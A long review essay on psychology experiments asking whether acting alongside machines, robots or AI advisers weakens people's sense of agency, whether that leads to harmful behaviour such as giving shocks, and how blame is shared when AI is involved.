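One possible reason people behave badly with machines is that they feel less in control of what happens. Psychologists have tested whether a machine's involvement weakens the feeling of control, separately from whether that leads to bad behaviour. Most of their experiments use joint action, in which a person and a machine can both act towards one outcome. The machine is a partner that neither takes instructions from the person nor gives any. The outcome is usually a tone or a few lost points, so nobody in these experiments does anything wrong.

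The answer depends on the measure. People asked to rate their control usually give somewhat lower ratings when a machine could also have acted. Results for intentional binding, which is measured through judgements of time, are mixed. Some suggest a weaker feeling of control and others a stronger one.

### A hidden partner and a tone

The best-known binding result comes from a 2011 experiment by Obhi and Hall, which *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes. Volunteers tapped a touchpad whenever they liked and heard a tone 200 milliseconds later. Their partner, hidden behind a curtain, was either a computer or a person secretly working with the researchers. The volunteers believed that the partner would cause the tone if it acted first, but their own taps always caused it. After each round, the researchers told them at random that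 they had caused the tone, that the partner had, or that it was impossible to tell. The volunteers used a clock to report when they had tapped or when the tone had sounded, and then said who they thought had caused it.

Participants believed what the researchers told them. With a human partner, they showed the same amount of binding whether they thought they or their partner had caused the tone. With a computer, they showed none, even in rounds where they correctly believed that they had caused the tone.

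Obhi and Hall explained this with the idea of a shared "we" identity. When two people do a task together, each supposedly registers whatever either of them does as something "we" did. One of their earlier experiments had suggested the same. Two people shared a space bar, and when one pressed it, the other had to press as soon as possible. Only the person who pressed first reported feeling responsible for the tone, but both showed binding.

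A shared identity would explain why binding persists when people act with a human partner. It explains less well why binding disappears for a person's own tap when the partner is a computer, since someone without a "we" to belong to can still think "I did that". According to Limerick and colleagues, Obhi and Hall speculated that people paired with a computer unconsciously come to believe they have no control over the task.

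Sahaï and colleagues point out that the result with human partners may be explained without a sense of "we". The volunteers always made the tap that caused the tone, and they were judging the time of their own tap, so they may have shown only the usual binding for their own action. This doesn't explain the result with the computer, where the researchers suggest that knowing the partner is not an intentional agent can override the signals that people get from their own movements.

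Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, reviewed the evidence for the idea that people acting together feel a merged "we", and recommended abandoning it until someone finds support for it. If people's own sense of agency merged into the group's, they should rate their own agency lower when they act in unison, but the ratings did not fall in an experiment where pairs made the same movements together. Le Besnerais and colleagues propose instead that people have one sense of agency for themselves and another for their partner, and that the two are linked. If so, acting with a partner who has no agency to sense would weaken a person's own sense of agency.

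They base this partly on several binding experiments with computers and robots, which they call "extremely consistent" in showing that a machine partner removes binding for the person's own contribution. But one of those experiments, led by their co-author Ouriel Grynszpan, seems to have found that a machine partner reduced binding without removing it. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes binding in that experiment as weaker with a machine than with a person, but still stronger than in a baseline where nobody acted.

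### More human machines and more automatic ones

If people bind less with a computer because they don't see it as an agent, a more human-looking machine should restore some of the binding. Sahaï tested this with a task in which two players watch one screen. One player presses a right-hand key for green circles and the other a left-hand key for red ones, and either colour can appear on either side. With a human partner, people respond faster to circles on their own side of the screen. They don't when they do their half of the task alone, which suggests that they keep a partner's half in mind. The difference disappeared with a computer partner. People also judged the gap between the computer's response and a tone to be equally long whether they worked with the computer or only watched it.

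In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* (2023), Sahaï and others had 28 people do the task with another person, a servomotor (a simple motor that moves to a set position) or a humanoid robot. Participants' time estimates suggested that their sense of agency fell sharply with the servomotor, both for their own actions and for the partner's, and was stronger with the humanoid.

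How a machine is described can matter as well as how it looks. Sahaï and colleagues describe an experiment by Stenzel and others in which everyone sat beside the same humanoid robot. Some participants had read that it was an intelligent, active agent, and others that it was a passive machine following fixed rules. Only those who thought it was an active agent responded faster to shapes on their own side. This shows that a description can change whether people keep track of a machine's half of a task. It does not show that the description changes how much control they feel.

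Binding also tends to weaken as a machine does more of the work. Limerick and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and others in which people had to avoid colliding with another plane. The more of the task the computer did, the longer people judged the gap between their key press and the sound that signalled whether they had succeeded. In an experiment by Coyle and others, a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted with mild help but fell significantly with medium and high levels. But in a joystick experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, binding fell with automation only when people missed the target.

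These experiments are weak evidence that merely having a machine partner reduces the sense of agency. Someone who does less of the flying has less control over the plane, so a weaker feeling of control may be accurate. A better test keeps the person's action the same and varies only whether something else could have acted.

### A robot, an air pump and a balloon

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested this question using ratings of felt control in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*. Thirty people sat opposite a small robot called Cozmo and watched a balloon on a screen inflate towards a pin. They could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. They always lost points for stopping it, but they lost fewer if they stopped it late, and they lost the most if it burst.

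In half of the blocks, Cozmo moved away from its own cube and went to sleep. In the other half, it stayed awake and could also stop the balloon, and when it did, the participant lost no points. After each round, participants rated their control over the number of points lost on a scale from 1 to 8. The main analysis covers only rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon. A light on the screen showed who had stopped it, so these participants, unlike Obhi and Hall's volunteers, knew when the action was theirs.

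A second experiment replaced the robot with two air pumps. The new pump always worked, but the old one sometimes broke down and stopped inflating the balloon, which saved the participant just as Cozmo would have. In a third experiment, participants played with Cozmo on one day and with a person on another.

| Who or what else could stop the balloon | Control rating when only the participant could | Control rating when either could |
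|---|---|---|
| Robot (30 people) | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Faulty air pump (30 people) | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Robot or person, averaged (26 people) | 6.58 | 6.28 |

The drop in feeling of control was statistically significant with the robot and in the third experiment, but not with the pump. In the third experiment, the drop did not differ significantly between robot and human partners. Worse results cannot explain the drop in the first experiment, because people lost slightly fewer points per round when Cozmo could act, and they generally felt more in control when they lost less.

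Ciardo and colleagues explain the drop with a theory that Beyer and others developed from experiments with human partners. Thinking about what a partner might do makes it harder for a person to decide what to do, and an action that was harder to choose feels less controlled. Sidarus and Haggard found some support for the link between difficulty and control in an experiment without partners. They asked people to press one key for the letter S and another for H, and placed distracting letters around it. When the distractors matched the other key, people responded more slowly and felt less control over the colour that appeared after the key press.

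Participants may have given lower ratings with the robot even if acting felt no different. Someone who stops the balloon while Cozmo is awake may reasonably think that the robot might have stopped it anyway, so less depended on them. But the old pump could also have saved the participant. If this reasoning fully explained the lower ratings, the pump should have lowered them as much as the robot did.

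The pump experiment is too imprecise to settle this. The estimated drop was 0.09 points, with a standard error at least as large, so the true drop could have been about 0.27, the same as with the robot. Ciardo and colleagues did not test whether the drops in the two experiments differed. The pump was also a strange comparison because it prevented the burst by failing to work. Ciardo and colleagues suspect that the talk of faulty equipment made people distrust the whole set-up, since with both pumps they stopped the balloon earlier and felt less in control than people in the robot experiments.

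In the third experiment, people's ratings of how human, alive or intelligent Cozmo seemed were unrelated to how much control they felt beside it. The experiment had only 26 participants, so it would have detected only a strong relationship. Still, the evidence that people must see a machine as an agent before it reduces their reported control is suggestive at best.

### A partner that exists only on a screen

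Ciardo and colleagues thought a physical body might be important, since a program that cannot move anything may not seem to act. Le and colleagues tested a partner with no body, a program called Bobby that appeared on the screen as a smiling emoji next to the player's straight-faced one. In their circle-stopping game, as in the balloon game, players lost fewer points the later they stopped the circle, but lost the most if it turned red. Bobby responded in 30 per cent of rounds, and only after the circle had passed 80 per cent of its maximum size.

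The analysis included 123 people from the first experiment and 102 from the second. The second experiment also had a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The figures cover only rounds in which the player stopped the circle. Psychologists usually interpret a lower binding score as a stronger sense of agency.

| Bobby's role | Control rating, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 | Binding score, experiment 1 | Binding score, experiment 2 |
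|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Could only watch | not tested | 69.7 | not tested | 0.87 |
| Could stop the circle | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people reported less control but showed more binding. Based on the scores in the first experiment, a player would judge an 800-millisecond gap to last 784 milliseconds when alone and 728 milliseconds when beside Bobby.

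The evidence that ratings dropped is much stronger than the evidence that binding changed. Le and colleagues report how many times more likely their data would be if a difference existed than if it did not. For the ratings, the figure was 7.5 in the first experiment and more than 1,000 with both experiments combined. For binding, the corresponding figures were 2.3 and 3, which are only weak evidence of a change.

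People felt significantly less control when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched. Being watched made no detectable difference compared with playing alone, so Bobby's presence alone did not lower the ratings. Binding did not change detectably when Bobby watched either, but it also did not differ significantly between the watching and acting conditions. It is therefore unclear whether any increase in binding depends on the partner's ability to act, although Le and colleagues lean towards that view.

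They suggest that the two measures reflect different processes. A player who is alone has to act to avoid the worst result, but a player with a partner can leave it to the partner, so acting becomes more of a choice. Earlier research found that having more options strengthens binding. When the same player later thinks about how much control they had, they remember that Bobby might have acted and rate their control lower.

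Some of the drop in ratings could come from the rounds that the analysis left out. Bobby acted only when the circle was large, so it replaced some of the late stops that players would otherwise have made. Those stops would have lost them the fewest points. If people felt more in control when they lost less, as they did in the balloon game, leaving out those rounds would lower the average rating. The watching condition does not rule this out, since Bobby never intervened there. Le and colleagues found that how often people acted did not explain the ratings, but they do not report adjusting for points lost. Ciardo and colleagues did adjust for points and still found a drop, so the omitted rounds probably do not explain all of it.

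Le and colleagues also measured how readily people attribute human qualities to machines and other non-human things. People who did this more readily did not report less control or show more binding. Since the emoji also lowered ratings, this makes it less likely that a machine has to seem human to have an effect.

Obhi and Hall's result is hard to reconcile with this one. It implies that people should have shown little or no binding beside Bobby, but they showed plenty compared with the baseline score of 1.10. One relevant difference is that Bobby's actions produced a different tone and the screen showed who had acted, whereas Obhi and Hall deliberately left people unsure. *Social Agency as a continuum*, which classifies the ways people act around one another, lists such uncertainty among the things that can blur the line between self and other. Perhaps a computer partner reduces binding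 only when people can't tell who did what, but none of these experiments varied that directly.

### Sharing the controls

Woolford and Suzuki let the computer move the participant's hand. They recruited 46 students, in pairs, and gave each student a motorised arm that controlled a cursor. The students had to push the cursor into one of two virtual buttons, which produced a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and then estimate the delay.

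When two people worked together, the cursor stayed at the midpoint between their positions, and each felt a pull towards it. They felt almost nothing when they moved alike, but felt each other's resistance when they disagreed. The computer partner picked a button at random and did not switch. It kept adjusting its position so that the midpoint moved straight to that button, pulling the participant's hand along.

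| | Alone | With the computer | With a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported agency (−3 to +3) | 2.57 | −2.24 | 0.24 |
| Average estimate of a 300 ms delay | 314 ms | 341 ms | 387 ms |
| Average estimate of a 500 ms delay | 489 ms | 491 ms | 507 ms |
| Average estimate of a 700 ms delay | 682 ms | 632 ms | 661 ms |

People reported almost five points less agency with the computer than alone, on a scale that spans six points. Their estimates of the three delays averaged 495 milliseconds alone, 488 with the computer and 518 with a person, but the differences were not statistically significant. If binding measured the feeling of control, the estimates should have been considerably longer with the computer than alone.

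Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what their movements will do. The computer took away the choice of button, but it moved so smoothly that people could tell when the button would click. A human partner was harder to predict. In human pairs, people who felt they had pressed the button intentionally showed more binding than those who did not, and the partner who tended to lead showed more than the one who followed. On this account, Grynszpan's machine partner may have reduced binding because it sometimes led and sometimes gave way, which made its timing uncertain.

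The experiment had no baseline in which people merely watched, so it cannot show that binding occurred in any condition, only that average estimates of the delay did not differ detectably between conditions. Those averages may also hide a difference. When people shared control, their estimates bunched towards the middle of the range, too long for short delays and too short for long ones, perhaps because they were less sure how long the delay was.

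Predictability doesn't easily explain Obhi and Hall's result either. In their experiment, the tone always followed the volunteer's tap by 200 milliseconds, so it was equally predictable with both partners.

### What does binding measure?

The disagreement extends beyond machines to whether binding reflects intention or only cause and effect. Suzuki and others tested this in virtual reality in 2019. Participants either pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it or saw the button move by itself. They judged the delay before a tone to be about as short when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, but they reported more agency when they pressed it.

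Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, challenged that result. They noticed that estimates in the original study had drifted towards the middle of the range, which could have hidden a difference, so they presented each delay in a separate block to make it less uncertain. Their 26 participants estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it, so binding was strongest when they pressed it themselves. Active presses still produced more binding when the delays were mixed, as in the original. A closer copy of the original experiment also failed to reproduce its findings, so mixing the delays cannot be the only reason the studies disagree.

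They take this as support for the role of intention, but people who press a button also feel their hand move, unlike people who watch a virtual hand. To separate intention from the feeling of movement, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that involved no movement, making all three about equally predictable. Estimates were shorter after a movement than after an outside event, but no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one.

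Both sets of results make sense if moving one's body shortens the perceived interval and intending to move it adds little. This could also explain why the original experiments found the opposite for involuntary movements, since a hand that moves without warning is less predictable as well as unintended. It does not fit the 2019 result, in which a virtual hand was enough to shorten the interval, but Wiesing and Zimmermann could not reproduce that result.

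Le and colleagues defend the measure, citing work by Borhani and others and by Scott and others to argue that binding can still reveal intentional action if the baseline holds causality constant. This is sound in principle, because if two conditions differ only in whether someone meant to act, nothing else can explain a difference in binding. But two such conditions are hard to find. In Le and colleagues' own baseline, people did not press anything, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of intending to act from the effect of moving a finger.

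Their comparison between playing alone and playing with Bobby avoids this problem, because players pressed the same bar on purpose and heard the same tone in both conditions. But it cannot show an effect of intention, because players acted intentionally both times. Le and colleagues interpret binding as a sign of how strongly the mind links an action to its effect, and the ratings as a sign of how people consciously assign responsibility. So even if working with Bobby strengthens binding, it would be a mistake to conclude that people secretly felt more responsible for the result.

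### The drop in reported control

When a machine partner could act but left the person's own action alone, control ratings fell by about 4 to 10 per cent of the length of the scale. Le and colleagues found a small effect in their first experiment (0.28 standard deviations) and a moderate one in their second (0.58). Le Besnerais and colleagues likewise report that, in research on joint action between people, a partner has only a minor effect on how much control people say they have. The far larger drop that Woolford and Suzuki found is not comparable, because their computer actually took most of the control away.

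Human partners lower the ratings too. In the balloon game, the ratings did not differ significantly between robot and human partners. Similarly, Kirchkamp and Strobel found that people felt less responsible when they shared a decision with either a person or a computer. The evidence supports an effect of having someone or something else that could act, with little sign that the effect is stronger for machines than for people.

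Ciardo and colleagues also collected the ratings after people had seen how many points they had lost, and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the partner changed the experience of acting or only the later judgement. Binding was meant to resolve this without relying on what people report, but it has not yet given consistent results with machine partners.

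## Does a weaker feeling of agency make people behave worse?

The argument that machines lead people into wrongdoing by weakening their sense of agency assumes that machines weaken this feeling and that the weaker feeling changes what people do. Le and colleagues, among others, found some support for the first assumption in people's ratings of control, but their games gave players nothing wrong to do. Testing the second assumption requires experiments in which people can harm someone. The psychologist Emilie Caspar and various co-authors have run several, using real electric shocks.

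### Acting under orders

In the 2016 experiments by Caspar and colleagues, participants could harm another person for money, choosing freely in 60 trials and following an experimenter's orders in another 60. The delay between their key press and a tone averaged 500 milliseconds. Participants judged it to be 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 under orders, and the longer estimate means there was less binding under orders.

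The experiment began with 60 women, but two were excluded because their estimates did not rise with the real delays. Of the remaining 58, 39 could take money from their partner and 19 could give shocks. A second experiment used only shocks and kept 20 of its 22 women. When they chose freely, they estimated the delay at 366 milliseconds and rated their responsibility at 87 out of 100. Under orders, the figures were 424 milliseconds and 35.

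People pressed a key themselves in both conditions, so finger movement cannot explain the difference, though it might in much of the research on binding. In the first experiment, people always chose freely before they followed orders, and their estimates may have drifted over time. But a later study that varied the sequence found the same effect.

Orders lengthened the estimates whether or not the person harmed anyone on that trial. The loss of agency therefore seems to come from being told what to do, as much when the order is to spare someone as when it is to hurt them.

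Caspar and colleagues suggest that a weaker feeling of agency may help to explain why so many people comply with harmful orders. Their experiments could not test that, because the experimenter decided how many shocks to order. In the second experiment, people gave about 19 shocks in 60 trials when they were free to choose, while the experimenter ordered 30. The simplest explanation for the higher number under orders is that the experimenter asked for more.

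Some evidence suggests that people obey even when binding does not weaken. In 2021, Caspar and colleagues had one member of each of 30 pairs do the task in a brain scanner and the other outside it. After excluding five of the scanned participants, they analysed 25 people in each setting. Orders weakened binding by an average of 16 milliseconds outside the scanner but made no difference inside it. The people in the scanner still disobeyed only 1.4 of 48 orders on average, compared with 2.0 outside. Their ratings of responsibility fell by more than 60 per cent under orders, so their obedience was accompanied by a weaker feeling of responsibility. But almost everyone obeyed in both settings, so there was little variation in obedience for any feeling to explain.

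### When someone else carries out the order

If people lose some of their sense of agency when they follow orders, the person giving the orders might gain it. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this with 36 women in groups of three, excluding one woman for unreliable time estimates. The women took turns as the commander, the executor who pressed the key, and the victim. In one condition, the executor freely chose whether to shock the victim while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided, and both earned five cents for each shock.

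Executors' estimates of the delay rose from 437 milliseconds when they chose freely to 487 when they followed orders. Commanders' estimates averaged 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they watched somebody else decide, so deciding that the victim should get a shock produced no more binding than watching. Commanders also showed less binding than the same women did when they chose and pressed the key themselves.

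The commanders nevertheless rated their responsibility at 82 out of 100, not significantly below the 89 they reported as free executors. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly. The time estimates are also an unreliable guide, because the commanders spoke their orders instead of pressing a key, and binding may depend heavily on moving one's own body. In a second experiment, commanders pressed a key to send their orders and judged the delay from that key press. They still showed no more binding when the executor had to obey than when the executor could ignore the order.

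In the first experiment, the women ordered an average of 31.6 shocks in 60 trials as commanders and gave 29.2 as free executors, and they showed less binding as commanders. This fits a link between weaker agency and worse behaviour. But if the drop in agency had caused the extra shocks, the women with the largest drop should have added the most, and Caspar and colleagues found no such relationship. With 35 participants and an average difference of just over two shocks, they could easily have missed a weak one.

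The second experiment reversed the difference. The researchers recruited 33 women and excluded two. The remaining 31 gave an average of 36.3 shocks as free executors and ordered an average of 31.3 as commanders. Commanders behaved almost exactly as they had in the first experiment, but free executors gave more shocks.

Caspar and colleagues attribute the extra shocks to what the victim could find out. In the first experiment, everyone in the room knew who had decided on each shock. In the second, the commander's instruction appeared on a screen that the victim could not see, even on trials when the executor was free to ignore it. An executor who chose to give a shock could therefore let the victim think she was only obeying. These executors rated their responsibility at 83 and showed more binding than they did under orders, so their sense of agency did not seem much weaker. If this explanation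 is right, they gave more shocks because they could hide their choice. However, the researchers thought of it only after seeing the result, and they did not randomly assign participants to the two experiments.

They also cite one of Milgram's variations, in which obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent when participants watched another person carry out the punishment. Distance from the act can evidently affect conduct greatly, but Milgram did not measure the sense of agency, so the result does not show that a change in that feeling caused the rise.

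### A robot that delivers the shock

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, replaced the human executor with a machine in one of three conditions. Participants watched the victim's hand on live video and sent an order to shock or not to shock. In two conditions they were commanders who decided for themselves. The executor was a person in one of these and a robot in the other, a simple mechanical device that pressed the button. In the third condition they were intermediaries who passed on the experimenter's orders to a human executor. They earned five cents for every shock in all three conditions.

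Caspar and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first study, which had 40 participants and used a brain scanner, they excluded two people who did the opposite of what the experimenter ordered. They could use the brain scans of only 23, mostly because many others had given too few shocks. The second study, with 48 participants, recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Its figures for shocks and responsibility cover everyone, but the analysis of time estimates covers 28 people and the analysis of brain activity covers 30.

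| | Commanding a person | Commanding a robot | Passing on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks, first study | 24.3 of 60 | 24.1 of 60 | 24.6 of 60 |
| Shocks, second study | 22.5 of 60 | 22.6 of 60 | 27.5 of 60 |
| Felt responsibility (0–100), first study | 81 | 82 | 56 |
| Felt responsibility (0–100), second study | 76 | 86 | 56 |

Intermediaries felt much less responsible than commanders in both studies. In the second, they also sent more shocks, but the experimenter had again asked for 30. Across the two studies, 20 of the 88 participants reported refusing to pass on at least some orders to give a shock.

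Binding did not differ between the three conditions, and the data favoured no difference by about 28 to 1. Participants never pressed the shock button themselves in this experiment, so it cannot show whether their sense of agency was low or high in all three conditions.

One brain response to the victim's pain was stronger when the robot had pressed the button than when a person had. The difference appeared between about 340 and 440 milliseconds after the shock. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders can shift some responsibility onto a human executor but not onto a mechanical device. The higher responsibility ratings in the second study fit that explanation. Both the ratings and the brain response are evidence against the idea that a machine always distances people from the harm they cause.

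The evidence for this is thin. Two later brain signals that also respond to another person's pain did not differ between the robot and the person. The scans in the first study showed no difference either, though with 23 people they could have detected only a large one. The responsibility ratings in that study were also nearly identical. The robot was crude, and people might find it easier to share responsibility with a chatbot.

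The numbers of shocks are the most informative figures on how feeling responsible relates to behaviour. In the second study, people felt ten points more responsible when they commanded the robot and responded more strongly to the victim's pain, but they ordered just as many shocks. If feeling responsible restrains people, they should have ordered fewer. Perhaps ten points is too small a change to affect behaviour, or perhaps people noticed the difference only when Caspar and colleagues asked them about it at the end.

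### Why people who felt less agency gave more shocks

The same study has the most direct evidence for the link. Commanders who showed less binding ordered more shocks (a correlation of 0.44), as did those who felt less responsible (0.39). Caspar and colleagues conclude that feeling like the author of an action, and responsible for its outcome, plays a part in decisions to spare others.

With only 28 people, the true correlation between binding and shocks could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The analysis also excluded everyone who gave fewer than 5 or more than 55 shocks in any condition, because the researchers needed to compare trials with and without a shock. This removed the people most determined to spare the victim or to take the money.

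One possible explanation for such a correlation is that giving shocks itself lengthens the time estimates. In the two 2018 experiments, people judged the delay to be 13 and 28 milliseconds longer when the victim got a shock. Someone who ordered many shocks would then have a longer average estimate even if their sense of agency had no effect on what they chose. The 2022 study found inconclusive evidence for this effect, but even a small effect could contribute to the correlation.

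Personality could also affect both. Callous or impulsive people may give more shocks and feel less agency when they command, without one causing the other. In the 2022 studies, people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits ordered more shocks. In 2018, women with higher psychopathy scores showed a larger drop in binding when they went from pressing the key themselves to giving orders.

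The correlation is also harder to interpret because Caspar and colleagues compared each person's estimates with that person's own average across all the conditions. A commander with a high score therefore showed less binding when deciding than when passing on orders, but did not necessarily have a weak sense of agency overall.

Robots are unlikely to affect conduct through the brain response they strengthened, because that response was not detectably related to the number of shocks people ordered. People whose brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain in the two later signals ordered fewer shocks, but those signals did not differ between the robot and the person.

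### Military cadets with an AI adviser

In the shock experiments, the machine only carried out decisions. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* tested an AI that gave input before people decided. Military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others nearby. Only some of the situations were morally challenging. The cadets completed three blocks, one without an AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

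The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally challenging situations, and the cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. An implicit measure suggested that their sense of agency was stronger in the morally challenging situations than in the others. The two measures therefore moved in different directions, as they often do in research on machine partners.

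The cadets felt less responsible with the conservative AI as well as the aggressive one. If they moved towards whatever each system favoured, the same loss of responsibility went with more attacks in one block and fewer in another, so the direction of the change came from the advice rather than from feeling less responsible. Feeling less responsible might still have made them readier to accept advice of either kind. An experiment could test that by lowering participants' sense of responsibility while keeping the advice the same.

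AI advice does not always change military decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI-generated input had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they trusted what they could see for themselves. An AI adviser may have more influence when the situation is unclear or the choice is morally difficult.

### When people choose whether to involve the AI

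Tontrup and Sprigman argue for the link more directly. They found that people who involved ChatGPT in dividing $10 gave less and tended to hold it more responsible. ChatGPT only carried out the transfer, by telling the recipient a code needed for the payment. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that handing over even this step made it morally easier to keep more of the money.

However, participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how much they gave. Suppose that, before hearing about ChatGPT, 35 out of 100 people have decided to give $2 and the other 65 have decided to give $4. If the 35 then involve ChatGPT because they feel awkward about the small gift, those who involve it will give $2 less than those who do not, even though ChatGPT has not changed what anyone gave.

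Tontrup and Sprigman's partial answer is that generous people were more likely to involve the AI. But when generous people want to keep the money, they have more reason to look for an excuse, because a selfish choice would trouble them more. The wish to keep the money could therefore cause both the small gift and the use of ChatGPT.

Their control condition replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program, but the problem remains if one compares only the people who used each of them. ChatGPT may attract people looking for something to blame, while the program may attract people who are just curious. It would be better to compare *everyone* offered ChatGPT with everyone offered the program, if the offers were assigned at random. In the example above, the average gift would be $3.30 in both groups if ChatGPT only sorted people by what they already intended. A lower average in the ChatGPT group would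 show that the offer itself had made people less generous.

The finding about responsibility has a similar weakness. People may involve the AI because they think it can bear responsibility, or they may come to think so because they want to involve it. Hüholt and Szech found that people who could delegate to an AI had a higher opinion of its moral abilities, which points to the second explanation. Hüholt and Szech also describe work by Dong and Bocian (2024), in which people held an AI more responsible for their own transgressions than for other people's.

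### What a causal test would need

None of these experiments changed only how much agency people felt and then measured whether they behaved worse. Orders and advice change the feeling of agency but also tell people what to do, and a human executor gives them someone else to blame. The evidence therefore does not establish that a weaker feeling of agency causes wrongdoing. In several cases, feelings and behavior did not change together, most clearly when commanders felt more responsible with a robot executor but ordered no fewer shocks.

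The large experiments on machine delegation do not show whether a weaker feeling of agency makes people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues asked principals about their feelings, but the answers showed no clear pattern. Even a clear pattern would have been ambiguous, because the principals answered after deciding whether to cheat. A cheater who reports feeling little responsibility may have felt that way beforehand or may be excusing what they have just done.

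Hüholt and Szech came closer to varying responsibility itself. They told some participants that their choice between two charities could lead to a real donation and told others that it was hypothetical, so that the first group had more to feel responsible for. But they measured whether people preferred to delegate the decision, and neither charity was a wrong choice.

Researchers can change people's sense of agency before they face a temptation. Caspar and colleagues cite one experiment in which remembering a time of little power reduced people's sense of agency, and another in which a training session that emphasised responsibility strengthened it. An experimenter could randomly assign people to such a session, check that it had changed their sense of agency, and then give everyone the same die-roll task with the same machine. The training might make people more honest simply by reminding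 them of their morals, so another group should receive a moral reminder that doesn't affect their sense of agency. If the training reduced cheating and the reminder did not, that would be good evidence that the feeling of agency affects what people do.

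## Does a machine's involvement reduce the blame a person receives?

Someone might join in a wrong because they expect others to blame them less if a machine is involved. The blame others actually assign afterwards can't affect that decision, but researchers have measured it much more often than they have measured the expectation.

The answer also depends on whom the person is compared with. Someone who follows bad advice from an AI system might receive less blame than someone who acted alone, but no less than someone who followed bad advice from a human. Some of the findings below seem to conflict mainly because the researchers made different comparisons.

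### Punishing people who followed bad advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, let people pay to punish selfishness. They first had 60 participants choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some of these participants had read advice from a person or GPT-4 to choose one option or the other, and the rest had no advice.

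A representative US sample of 633 other people then acted as evaluators. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. Evaluators knew what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not read the advice itself. Each evaluator judged every combination of advice and behaviour.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
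|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| To be selfish, from the AI | 4.33 |
| To be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| To be generous, from the AI | 6.03 |
| To be generous, from a person | 6.21 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Leib and colleagues had predicted that human advice would reduce it more, but the difference was close to zero, with a 95 per cent interval of about a third of a point either way. That interval is fairly narrow compared with the effect of the advice itself, which was about one point.

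The excuse saved a selfish decision-maker only about 13 pence on average, compared with the £1.60 they gained by choosing the selfish option. People who ignored advice to be generous received more punishment than people who had no advice.

Evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, which may have led them to pay less attention to the adviser. In a follow-up survey, about a third of respondents who correctly predicted the results said that punishment should focus on the decision-maker. But the evaluators also divided responsibility between the two, on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for the AI. This difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that evaluators assign, if anything, slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than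 to a human one.

### When a delegate makes a mistake

One experiment suggests that people can avoid blame more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people at a German university each solve ten logic puzzles, then choose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made mistakes as often as the people in the room did. The researchers picked one answer at random, and a third person earned extra money if it was right. That person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

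When the answer was wrong, people with access to the algorithm received an average bonus of €1.30 if they had delegated and €0.85 if they had used their own answer. In the group with human delegates, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the difference in the algorithm group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

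The evidence for that comparison is weak. One gap was significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ reliably, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that, if the kind of delegate made no difference, a contrast this large would occur by chance about one time in five. People who delegated to the algorithm also received somewhat larger bonuses when the answer was *right*, though not significantly so. Participants may have approved a little more of using an algorithm, whatever the outcome.

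Nobody in this experiment did anything wrong, and delegating was often sensible, especially for people who were bad at the puzzles. The result may show that people forgive an honest decision that turns out badly, which is different from forgiving someone who used a machine to cheat.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people assign a person more responsibility if their teammate is an AI than if the teammate is human. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about someone who processed bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An investigation had found the team responsible for an error or violation, but the story didn't show which member had caused it.

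Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the team's two members, where 50 meant an equal split. Some imagined being on the team, and others judged somebody else.

| What went wrong | Whom participants judged | Share beside an AI | Share beside a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
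| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not afford (study 3) | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

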